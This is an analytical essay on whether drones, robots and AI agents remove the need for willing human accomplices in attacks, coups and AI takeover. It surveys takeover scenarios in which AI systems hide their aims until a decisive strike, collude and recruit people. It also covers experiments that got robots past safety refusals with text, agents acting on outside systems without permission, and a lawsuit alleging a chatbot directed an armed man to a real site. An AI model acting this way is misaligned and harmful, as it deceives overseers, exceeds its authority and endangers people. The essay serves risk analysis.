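According to the substitution argument, a new weapon adds only the harm its user could not have done with an old one. If a man who would have killed ten people with a car kills ten with drones instead, the number of deaths is the same.

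Older weapons are hard to improve on for random killing. Kallenborn and colleagues note that affordable commercial drones carry a few pounds at most, and ask why a terrorist would not simply fill a truck with explosives, as the Oklahoma City bombers did. Russell himself estimated that a truck bomb in a crowded market kills 50 to 100 people. If one drone in four got through and each of those killed one person, as in the film, an attacker would need 200 drones to match the lower figure and 400 to match the higher one.

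Readers who discussed Choussat's article online in 2026 raised the same objection. One thought that a rifle or a truck would kill far more people for the same effort. Another pointed out that anyone who wants to kill everybody in an area can already bomb or besiege it, and that armies struggle instead to kill only the fighters who live among civilians. A third replied that drones could threaten many more people with the same weight of explosive, and that terrorists would value the shock.

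There is some evidence that terrorists value the fear drones cause. War on the Rocks quotes an Islamic State newsletter that celebrated a 2017 drone attack as "a new source of horror". A group that thinks this way might choose drones even if a truck would kill more people, which would reduce deaths but increase fear.

The argument is much weaker where a truck or a rifle can't reach the victim, as with a well-guarded head of state. Kallenborn and colleagues also describe "mass discriminatory terrorism", in which an attack targets many specific people and leaves most others unharmed. They imagine drones with facial recognition moving through the US Congress and attacking only the terrorists' political opponents, which a truck bomb couldn't do. The commenter who thought rifles and trucks were better suited to random attacks made an exception for assassination, and worried about capable, disillusioned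 people who feel they have little to lose.

There is little evidence for this exception. The exploding drones used against Nicolás Maduro in 2018 failed to kill him. That attack suggests that getting a drone near a guarded person isn't enough to kill them, but a single failure with early equipment doesn't show that later attempts will fail.

The argument that attackers could use other means instead of drones also assumes that they are willing to be at the scene. A man in Lisbon would have to travel to Oslo to drive a car into a window there, so he gains more from drones than a local attacker who has a car.

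The argument fails for an attack with Russell's 100,000 weapons, because a few people couldn't drive enough trucks to kill a city's population. But an attack that large needs a factory or a friendly government, and a government that wants to destroy a city can already use bombs.

### One drone or several

Kallenborn and colleagues give several reasons for a terrorist who has chosen drones to use more than one. All else being equal, five drones do five times the damage of one. Several drones can also overwhelm defences, because some detectors follow only one drone at a time and a net gun can't fire fast enough to stop a group. Each extra drone also gives an assassin, who needs only one hit, another chance at the target.

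The main reason to think the danger is overstated is that somebody has to fly the drones. Buying 50 drones is fairly easy, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. Kallenborn and colleagues cite research by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who estimated that a pilot's performance drops sharply beyond about four drones. At four each, 50 drones need 13 pilots, who must also coordinate with one another. A large organisation might train that many, but a small group would struggle, and a small cell or lone attacker would find it almost impossible.

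One pilot can manage many more drones if software lets them share their positions and avoid each other and obstacles. A fully autonomous swarm needs no pilot but takes far more skill to build, because the drones have to combine data from different sensors and coordinate their movements. States have demonstrated large swarms, but Kallenborn and colleagues think terrorists would find this much harder. They advise governments to prepare for a broad range of attacks and to weigh the cost of protecting each target against the risk it faces.

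### Armed groups and smaller crews

Kallenborn's point that terrorist organisations have trouble with money and loyalty leads to a more general objection to the last-mile argument. Members of armed groups quarrel, defect, inform on each other and get caught, and better weapons don't prevent any of this. If betrayal and arrest stop most plots, most would still fail with cheaper weapons.

Autonomy weakens this objection by making the group smaller. Suppose each member independently has a 10 percent chance of leaving, talking or getting arrested before the attack, and any of these ends the plot. A group of *m* people then has a 0.9ᵐ chance of reaching the day of the attack. That is about 25 percent for the 13 pilots above, 73 percent for three people using software instead of pilots, and 90 percent for one person.

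The calculation understates the small crew's risk, because it gives every member the same risk however much work he has to do. If three people must obtain, store, prepare and test 50 drones, each has more chances to make a mistake than if 13 people share the work. A crew of three is also less likely to include someone who can write the software. A participant in the online discussion of Choussat's article thought this would defeat most terrorists. In his view, they have few highly skilled people, intelligence services watch them closely, and they can't easily hide a large and expensive programme that needs repeated trials. He made an exception for groups that behave partly like states, such as Hezbollah or the Houthis, but thought fear of retaliation would restrain them.

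Another participant replied that small, mobile cells have less to fear from retaliation, and that terrorists would not need to develop such drones themselves once large armies had made them a standard product. The sceptic accepted that the parts were already standard but thought the software was not. Scharre's remark about the cost of copying software suggests that the lack of standard software might not hold groups back for long. The first group to use autonomous drones would need good engineers, but after a working program leaked, later groups would need only a copy of it.

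The sceptic also rejected the common saying that a terrorist has to succeed only once. A large shipment of drones would cost millions of dollars, he argued, and a government that found one would tighten its borders and attack the group that sent it. Each failure would therefore make the next attempt harder. This is a good argument about large attacks, but it is weaker for somebody with five drones, who has no large shipment to lose.

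Kallenborn and colleagues want the authorities to work with drone makers and sellers so that companies know when to report bulk purchases or unusual interest in software for controlling many drones at once. These signs depend on the number of drones, so they remain even if the crew shrinks to one person. They would help little against an assassin who needs only one drone.

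## The case that an AI system could use machines or people to act physically

Anyone involved in a plot could betray it. An AI system acting for itself could in principle run a plot with nobody else in it, and several writers on AI risk have tried to work out how. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish this case, which they call misalignment, from misuse. A terrorist who uses AI to steer his drones is an example of misuse, because a person intends the harm and the AI may work exactly as its makers designed it. An AI system is itself a principal only when it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals nobody meant it to have.

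An AI system is software that can run in many copies, so destroying one copy leaves the others intact. It has no body, so it needs a last-mile agent for every physical act, and losing an agent sets it back very little.

Software is hard to destroy only once it has spread to computers its opponents can't find or don't dare to attack. Copies need computers to run on, and large AI systems need a great many. If most of those computers are in a few well-known places, governments can shut them down.

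### Three scenarios and the place of drones in them

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic version of this argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. In his scenario, the system first improves itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally carries out its plan openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

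In Bostrom's scenario, an AI system first acts physically by manipulating people and hacking machines, and later by inventing machines of its own. He briefly mentions mosquito-like robots that seek out their targets as one example of what such a system might build. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's inference that greater intelligence brings greater power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

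Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, wanted an argument that would survive this objection. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes systems that are only as capable as a person working remotely, and asks how many there could be. He supposes that training the first one takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running a copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers that did the training could then supply

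10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough for roughly 300 million copies to work for a year each, which is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Both inputs are rough. If a copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 30 million, still more than ten times the US forces.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about these people, and therefore about AI systems without bodies. The systems could recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names and so give the systems what he calls a headquarters. By then, people might also have put the systems in charge of military drones, which the systems could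 use mainly to defend the headquarters rather than to assassinate people.

He deliberately doesn't address why AI systems would want any of this. He assumes that they coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason", so the essay can show at most that they would be dangerous if they did.

AI 2027, a fictional month-by-month forecast, is more specific about machines. In its darker ending, the American AI system Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrible new weapons, while the Chinese system makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones for new factories. Agent-5 directs the human workers there through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. The two armies acquire swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized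 ones.

The two AI systems then make a secret deal and merge into one. In 2030 the merged system kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers. In the summary of AI 2027, the system acts only once it has enough robots to keep industry going without people.

None of these scenarios depends on cheap, expendable drones. Bostrom and *AI 2027* both describe a system that hides until it can win outright, and Karnofsky describes systems that mostly behave well until they see a chance to win together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, similarly suggests in *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* that a superintelligent system would avoid alarming anybody until it was confident of a successful first strike, except perhaps to cause chaos or distract people. For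 such a system, killing one official with a drone would usually be too risky, because the investigation might expose it. The last-mile argument applies better to a less capable or less patient system, which has received much less attention.

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the scenario gives advanced AI to only one side. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people would have it too and could use it to defend themselves. Karnofsky had already considered a balance of power among many AI systems, and thought it would fail if the systems were willing to work together against humans. The disagreement is largely about whether systems built by rivals would collude. AI 2027 depicts them colluding, but gives no evidence for this beyond the story itself.

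### People as the agents

The Physical AI Safety Institute is a new non-profit that works on the safety of robots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, by its founders, says it would certainly be easier for today's leading AI systems to get people to do something physical than to control a robot that does it. The institute calls the need to convince somebody to act the "human bottleneck".

An AI system would not need superhuman persuasion to get people to act for it. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that an AI system could talk anybody into anything, and holds that its plot would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Karnofsky lists methods ranging from deception and threats to honest promises of better treatment later. An AI system with money could also pay people, as governments do when they recruit strangers for sabotage. Many employees already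 follow instructions on a screen without meeting whoever issued them, and someone who took an ordinary job this way might never learn that the employer was a machine.

A courier who believes he works for a company can't tell the police about the AI system that hired him, which would protect it. But he can still describe the job, and the messages and payments remain as evidence. He can also refuse, get lost or become suspicious.

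The case people cite most often is a lawsuit against Google. Joel Gavalas, whose son Jonathan died in October 2025 aged 36, accuses the company of failing to make its Gemini chatbot safe, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. No court has yet tested his claims. BroBible's *Father Of Florida Man Sues Google, Blames Gemini AI Chatbot* reports that Google disputes the claim that its systems flagged Jonathan's account 38 times without anyone reviewing the conversations.

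In his complaint, the father alleges that Jonathan came to regard a voice version of Gemini as his wife, and believed that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (Fortune, 2026). On 29 September he allegedly drove to a storage centre near the airport, wearing tactical gear and armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that the chatbot allegedly told him to leave no witnesses. The Miami Herald reports that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" to destroy the evidence, and that the places and companies it named were real. No truck came, and over the next few days he allegedly received further assignments. He then took his own life. The father blames the chatbot for both the suicide and the trip to the airport (Angelo, 2026).

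If this is true, a chatbot got a vulnerable man to arm himself and travel to a real place. This doesn't show that Gemini had a goal, because chatbots tend to continue whatever story they and the user have begun, and a system doing only that could have written the same messages. The truck in the messages also didn't exist, and a system or person pursuing a result would have picked a real one. Anyone who had driven up to the storage centre that day might still have been hurt, since a chatbot can send a person to do harm without having a plan.

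By the family's account, he was armed and waiting, and the attack did not happen because the truck never arrived. This suggests that a robot in his place would not have carried out the attack either, contrary to the Physical AI Safety Institute's argument that a robot would have removed the human bottleneck that prevented it.

The case also suggests that an AI system that recruits people might have trouble hiding its role. The family's lawyers could describe the chatbot's instructions in detail because the conversations survived. An AI system that ran on its own servers could delete its copies, but it couldn't rely on every recruit to delete theirs.

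### Robots, drones and vehicles

A robot can't be bribed by the police or testify in court, but it has trouble with ordinary physical work. The most general robots now use robot foundation models, large AI models trained to turn camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, published research typically reports that these models succeed at 80 to 90 percent of tasks in controlled tests. If a job takes ten tasks in a row, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, the robot will finish the job 35 percent of the time. At 80 percent per task, it will finish 11 percent of the time.

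An attacker with cheap machines could accept 11 percent, as with the drones aimed at the window in Oslo. Humanoid robots are too expensive to throw away, and a kitchen or a street is harder to work in than a laboratory. The institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building such robots and their models, and expects the robots' dexterity to improve quickly. It says dedicated funding for their safety is close to zero. The institute is seeking donations for that safety work, so it has a reason to stress both figures.

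Drones and vehicles don't need hands while they move, so they are easier for software to operate than humanoid robots. Autonomous cars already carry passengers in several cities. But somebody has to charge a drone, repair it and bring it within range of its target. Without people to do this, an AI system's drones would soon run out of power. The system could avoid this problem by taking over machines that other people keep ready for use, or by waiting until people hand machines over, as they do in both Karnofsky's essay and AI 2027.

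As such machines become more common, an AI system or a person could take over more of them. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of robots and drones, list the use of civilian drones for terrorism among the large-scale risks. They also point out that a company can withdraw a chatbot centrally, but shutting down a fleet of robots may mean going to many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

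A principal would probably use both people and machines. People could do the fiddly work, such as unpacking and charging the machines, and the machines could do the part that most people would refuse. The people would still be witnesses, but only to the preparations.

### Whether safety training survives in a robot

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. If the models still refused such requests when controlling robots, a principal would have to find or build a machine that didn't refuse them.

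Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, and colleagues in the United States tested a range of AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) reports that the robots readily refused direct commands, such as to hit a person, but that the researchers got them to do hazardous things using text alone. In one trial, the robot dog picked out crowds of people as the best places for an explosive device. Perlo and colleagues, including Barez, cite earlier research that found similar weaknesses in four-legged robots and driving assistants.

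Barez's article does not give the team's number of attempts or success rate, so it shows that the safety training can fail but not how often. Picking out a crowd is also much easier than harming anyone in it.

In another test, described by the Physical AI Safety Institute, Sharrock and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude steer a robot. When a user asked for confidential material, Claude photographed the material and handed it over, although the same model refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text. The institute concludes that the training behind such refusals may restrict behaviour in a conversation without restricting the same behaviour elsewhere. One test of one model is weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is consistent with what Barez found.

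Barez argues that the difference arises because a chatbot can recognize a request for bomb-making instructions from the words alone, and should refuse it whoever is asking. A robot that tips a kettle makes the same movement whether the water goes into a mug or onto a child's hand, so the model has to understand the scene. Current models are much worse at that than at reading a request. He therefore wants physical limits, such as an emergency brake, that work even when the model is wrong.

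A person gave the orders in all these experiments, and no robot tried to hurt anyone on its own initiative, so the results are mainly evidence about misuse. But an AI system that sent instructions to robots running other models would be in the same position as the researchers, and might get past the models' refusals in the same way.

This gap also appears in how researchers classify the risks. Perlo and colleagues divide the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones, such as injury, surveillance, lost jobs and unclear liability. They split physical harm into purposeful and accidental. The purposeful harm they describe is intended by people, and they list misaligned behaviour among the causes of accidents. An attack by an AI principal would fit neither category well, because the system would have planned it and no human would have wanted it. It might also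 belong partly under economic risks, where they discuss the concentration of power and mention a coup that uses embodied AI.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, acted on outside systems without permission. These incidents make it harder to dismiss one part of the argument, that software would go beyond what its operators had authorised and reach into systems belonging to someone else.

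An AI system could act physically through a computer network. Some robots, drones and vehicles take instructions over networks, and so do many of the people who might work for the system. An agent that can get into a company's computers might be able to reach machines the company controls, or send the company's staff instructions that look genuine.

The incidents don't show an agent taking that second step. Breaking into a computer takes skill with software, but operating a machine in an unfamiliar place takes physical judgement that robot models still lack. Acting without permission also doesn't imply a wish to hurt people, since an agent can overstep its limits while pursuing the task it was given. That could still cause harm if the agent gained access to something dangerous, but such an agent is very different from the patient, hostile systems in the takeover scenarios.

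### Power, chips and repair

The main objection to the idea of an AI system directing physical attacks is that it would depend on the people it attacked. People provide the electricity, replacement chips and repairs its computers need, so a system that killed everyone would soon stop working.

People who expect AI to cause human extinction have taken seriously the possibility that it could act through machines. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, examines a scenario associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. In that scenario, an AI system invents microscopic machines that can copy themselves, which lets it prepare unseen and then kill everyone at once. The essay's alternative is that larger robots might be enough. But the system would still need enough of them to replace the human economy before it could survive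 without that economy.

The usual reply is that people will build those robots themselves because they are profitable, so the AI system would not need to hide the factories or force anyone to work in them. Alt and colleagues note that in the extreme case robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. AI 2027 estimates that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in under a year, based on the fact that a car plant today needs less than a year to produce vehicles that together weigh about as much as the plant. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years. In the AI 2027 scenario, growth becomes about 30 times faster, which would cut the doubling time to about eight months.

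The comparison with a car factory is weaker than it looks. A factory that produces its own weight in cars has not produced another factory, and it buys its steel, chips and machine tools from thousands of suppliers. A robot economy would have to make all of those too, and it could grow only as fast as its slowest industry, which could easily be advanced chipmaking. The reply shows that the dependence could shrink, but any estimate of how fast is a guess.

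An AI system's dependence on people is a strong objection to extinction scenarios, but it protects us much less against smaller harms, and hardly at all against an assassination. A burglar relies on the electricity grid and the shops as much as his victims do, but still burgles. An AI system with the goal of killing one person or wrecking one building could do it and go on using everything that people provide.

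An AI system's dependence on people lets them switch it off, provided they know which system to blame. That ability may weaken as machines take over a trade, because Alt and colleagues expect people to redesign the workplace around the machines and forget how to do the work. A hospital or port that could no longer run without its robots would be slow to turn them off on a suspicion.

### Evidence that would raise or lower concern

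The strongest evidence for the argument would be a documented case in which an AI system, without anyone suggesting it, recruited a person or took control of a machine to cause physical harm. A case in which an agent used a robot without permission to finish an ordinary task would be more ambiguous and matter less, but it would still provide the evidence missing from the 2026 incidents.

Even without an incident, concern should rise if robots began to complete long chains of tasks in unfamiliar places, and especially if they could charge, repair and deploy other machines without help. It should rise much further if a data centre, a power station and a chip factory could each run for months with no staff, because the objection that AI systems depend on people would then be much weaker. Outsiders would notice these changes because the companies responsible would advertise them.

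Concern should fall if robots kept failing at one in every five or ten tasks outside the laboratory despite the billions spent on them. It should also fall if independent teams tested safety training across many robots and found that it seldom failed, even when people tried hard to bypass it.

An AI system's use of people is harder to measure, because someone it successfully recruits might never know who hired him. Companies that run chatbots could help by reporting how often their systems urge someone to do something dangerous in the physical world, and whether a person reads the conversation when that happens. A trial in the Gemini case might show whether anyone read such conversations in one man's account.

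## The case that machines remove the need for willing soldiers and agents

Rulers and governments also depend on other people to do physical harm for them. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters needs soldiers who will do it, and a government that wants to burn down a warehouse abroad needs somebody to light the fire. Those people can refuse, leak the plan, change sides or hesitate until it is too late, so a ruler who doubts his troops may never give the order. Some researchers fear that obedient machines would remove this check.

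### Soldiers who refused and soldiers who obeyed

On 11 March 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment shot dead dozens of demonstrators in Petrograd, then the Russian capital. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again and killed their commander. Other regiments joined them within hours. Tsar Nicholas II abdicated four days after the shooting.

In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and a military court later sent him to prison for five years. His army entered the city under other officers and was among the units that fired on the crowds. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to several thousand.

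Refusal stops a ruler only if it spreads faster than he can find other people to carry out the order. The Chinese government could replace the one general who refused, but the tsar had no way to replace a whole garrison.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could free rulers from this problem. People who seize power have always needed many others to fight for them and run the government afterwards, but a few people could manage alone if AI systems did that work. A head of state might openly demand military systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. Someone who helps build the systems might instead secretly make them loyal to himself, and the army would then deploy them without knowing. The report also warns that a small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use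 it to plan a coup or design weapons.

The machines would not have to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. A country could therefore be at risk long before it had automated most of its army. But human soldiers would still matter for a long time, because a ruler with a few battalions of machines would need the rest of the army to stay in its barracks, and some units might intervene.

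### Whether people hold back

The argument depends on human soldiers holding back often enough for replacing them to matter. George Orwell described doing so while fighting in the Spanish Civil War, when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he didn't fire because he couldn't see a man in that state as one.

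Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, use this story to argue against autonomous weapons, even ones that obey the laws of war better than people do. Those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but don't oblige them to. A machine would use all the force the law allows, so it would have killed the man with the trousers. Other writers, including Leveringhaus, stress that a soldier can feel pity. Shany and Shereshevsky emphasize the soldier's freedom to choose, because he might also hold fire on a whim, and as long as he can, nobody on the battlefield is certain to die.

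Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks critics who make such arguments imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) says decades of psychological research show that people in danger do none of this reliably. He cites a figure that 90 percent of soldiers in the Vietnam War shot at the enemy in combat, and an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion can't prevent a killing that the soldier doesn't know is a mistake. Heller also points to a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He concludes that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them.

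Heller also doubts that sparing an enemy is always good. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring day and hadn't noticed he was exposed. They decided to scare him off. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

The evidence on how often soldiers fire is poor. After the Second World War, the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall claimed that no more than a quarter of the infantrymen in a typical action had used their weapons, but historians have since found little sign that he collected the data. The Vietnam figure also comes from men facing an enemy who was shooting at them, so it is much weaker evidence of how soldiers would act if a ruler ordered them to fire on unarmed people from their own country.

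Even if one soldier in ten always held fire, a unit of 1,000 would still have 900 who would shoot, enough for a massacre. Scattered acts of mercy like Orwell's save individuals, but to stop a ruler, soldiers have to refuse together, as they did in Petrograd. Statistics on how many men fire in battle don't measure how often that happens, and they leave out every order a ruler withheld for fear that soldiers would refuse it.

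### Machines that refuse

Whether a machine obeys an order depends on how it is designed. Heller notes that some roboticists think designers could build basic rules of war into an autonomous weapon so that no commander could override them. The weapon would then not attack anyone it recognised as a civilian, even on a direct order. Arkin has proposed requiring two people's permission to change such rules.

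To guard against coups, Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that AI systems refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single official control a military's AI.

If these safeguards worked, machines might be a better check than soldiers, because a whole fleet would refuse at once and no officer could frighten it into obeying. But a ruler might get the rules changed. If he appoints both of the people who must give permission, requiring two is no safer than requiring one. He could also leave the rules alone and have the protesters listed as enemy fighters. One software update could change ten thousand machines overnight, whereas he would have to persuade or threaten soldiers one by one.

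### The reply to Heller

Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of military technology, answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They know of no critic whose case depends on people in war being mostly good. They object that he compares real, flawed soldiers to a machine that nobody has built. He supports his claim about machine recognition with a company's own figure of 94.78 percent accuracy. Another figure, of nearly 95 percent, comes from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Neither figure is much evidence of how a machine would perform on a battlefield, where people hide and the weather is bad.

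They also think the setting matters more than the character of any one soldier. In their view, the worst moral danger arises when people surrender their judgement to a systematic, anonymous process of killing. In the earlier article *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) placed autonomous weapons in a long history of such processes, which degrade the killers as well as the victims. Keeping a person nominally in charge may not help much. They cite a report on an American targeting system whose users could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

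In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies that his opponents see people as the last barrier against unrestrained violence, while he sees them as its cause. He accepts that his view is a prediction that will prove wrong if the technology never becomes good enough. He says his critics can't name any evidence that would change their minds.

Heller is right that we need evidence to judge whether machines or soldiers make fewer mistakes, and Schwarz and Renic are right that he had little. But both sides are mostly discussing armies that want to obey the law. If a ruler wants to kill his opponents, accurate machines are more dangerous than clumsy ones because they would find more of the people he is looking for. Heller's case for autonomous weapons therefore doesn't answer the worry about coups, except through the proposal to build in rules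 the ruler can't change.

Heller does accept a related worry, that democratic governments will find it easier to start wars if machines replace soldiers and fewer soldiers die. He calls this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, although he adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

### Strangers hired for a single job

A state that wants to secretly do damage abroad needs far fewer people than a ruler facing a crowd, and it doesn't need their loyalty. Russia's recent campaign in Europe, which the Russian government denies, shows how little commitment those people need. *Russia's Shadow War Against the West* (Jones, 2025), a study for the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Trained officers carried out some of these acts of sabotage and violence,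 but for many others, Russian intelligence services found people online and paid them for a single act.

Dylan Earl, a small-time British drug dealer, used Telegram to contact people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. In March 2024, men he had recruited set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Two months later, a Ukrainian teenager started a fire at an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said his recruiters had promised him €10,000.

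That sum would buy about twenty front-line drones at $500 each, and if one in four got through, the buyer could expect five hits. On price alone, the drones are clearly the better choice. But small drones have a short range, so a distant government would still need someone to bring them near the target. It would have to pay for both the drones and a recruit, although the recruit's job would be easier and he might not have to know what it was for.

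Recruits are also unreliable in ways that machines are not. According to messages shown at Earl's trial, his contact complained that the men had started the fire before the two sides had coordinated. Amateurs get drunk, boast, film themselves and take the money without doing the work. But unlike a cheap drone, a recruit can find an unlocked door or come back the next night.

The arrests show how much evidence such people leave for investigators. Earl, whom a London court sentenced to 17 years in prison in October 2025, still had his conversations with his contact on his phone. That month Polish officials said they had detained 55 people on suspicion of working for Russian intelligence. In July 2024 somebody sent four parcels containing incendiary devices from Vilnius, and three of them caught fire, in Germany, Poland and Britain. Lithuanian prosecutors eventually named 15 suspects.

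These losses have not stopped the campaign, because the people caught are expendable to whoever hired them. A recruit may know only the name of a Telegram account, so he can describe his instructions in detail but can't prove who wrote them. A drone can't describe its instructions, though its parts and software may still help to trace a state sponsor. Governments therefore already have last-mile agents who are cheap, disposable and hard to connect to them. Machines would add most for the jobs hired strangers are least willing to do, such as killing, since far fewer people will kill somebody for money than will set fire to an empty warehouse.

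For larger operations, states often use proxies, such as militias they arm and train. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think AI might shorten the decades it takes to build a proxy network, but they call the evidence thin. They also expect autonomous systems and faster decisions to make proxies less deniable. A government can claim that a militia exceeded its orders more easily than it could blame a machine it had programmed itself.

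### The people a machine force still needs

The main objection to this is that machines need people too. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2011 that the US Air Force needed 168 people to keep a single Predator, a large remotely piloted drone, in the air for 24 hours. They included mechanics and the analysts who watched its video, and each of them could in principle have refused.

Small drones need far fewer people, but those people must be skilled. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far.

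Nobody has run a large force of autonomous weapons, so we can only guess how many people one would need. Suppose a ruler replaces 10,000 soldiers with 10,000 machines. He would need 500 technicians if each could look after 20 machines, or 100 if each could look after 100, plus programmers, commanders and suppliers. Even the smaller staff would be large enough for a leak or a strike, but a ruler could fill 500 posts with relatives, party members and well-paid foreigners, which he could hardly do with a whole army. If machines replaced the crew of three or the lone assassin in a small attack abroad, there may be almost nobody involved who could refuse to take part.

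A refusal by technicians would also come later than one by soldiers. The soldiers in Petrograd had seen the people they shot, but a technician who charges batteries in a hangar may not learn what the machines did until the next day. Charged and armed machines can work for a while without him, so a strike by technicians would do more to stop months of repression than a single night of killing. A refusal by suppliers would take even longer to have an effect, since a ruler can stockpile spare parts.

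A few of the remaining people would have far more power than any soldier. A programmer with access to the software could disable every machine at once, while a conscript who refused orders in 1917 withheld only his own rifle. The ruler would know this and would watch his programmers more closely than the tsar could watch a regiment.

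## How well expendable drones work in practice

If cheap drones usually fail, that might limit the harm they can do, or the attacker might just have to buy more of them. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies use huge numbers of small attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, estimates that in 2025 Russia produced around two million first-person-view drones and Ukraine close to three million. Many of the published success rates come from armies, ministries and manufacturers, which all have reasons to want the rates to be high.

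### One team's count

In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, reports statistics he kept during six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025. The drone hit the right target and exploded in 43 percent of the team's flights. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if we also count the missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Each hit therefore took a little over two flights, or three to five requests.

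Enemy jamming was the largest cause of failure and brought down 31 percent of flights. In about 10 percent, the drone reached the target but its charge didn't go off. Ukrainian jammers brought down about 3 percent by accident, and at least another 3 percent failed because other drones interfered with their signals. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining failures, roughly one flight in ten, were dead batteries, crashes into trees and power lines, and misses. A quarter of all the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. Wind, rain, snow and fog also kept drones on the ground, and few had night vision, though it is dark for 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter.

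Jajcay came home disillusioned because most of his team's flights were against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit. Fewer than 10% of its missions were strikes that only a first-person-view drone could have made. Each flight used up about $500 of equipment, while a mortar shell cost less than $100, so he advised NATO armies to invest in mortars first. This comparison matters less to a terrorist cell than to an army, because a cell has no mortar crews.

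His numbers are unusually credible because he counted failures as well as hits and had no drones to sell. But they describe one team in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front, and they may not apply to an attack elsewhere. An ordinary city has no front-line jammers or military drones competing for radio frequencies. Excluding the 37 percent of flights lost to jamming and interference, the team hit with 43 of every 63 flights, or 68 percent. But it also had a navigator, other aircraft to track the target, military explosives and daily practice, which an amateur would lack.

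Jajcay also found that flying became "effectively impossible" when enemy jammers were on. The formula for the window in Oslo assumes that failures are independent, so it would be much too optimistic here.

### The official counts

Ukraine's military has a separate branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026) reports the results that the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, announced for September to November 2026. His pilots flew 435,700 strike missions, hit 188,145 targets, and killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers. That is 43 targets hit per hundred strike missions, which matches Jajcay's figure, but probably by coincidence, because one mission can hit several targets and several missions can go after the same one. The pilots flew almost nine strike missions for each soldier killed or wounded.

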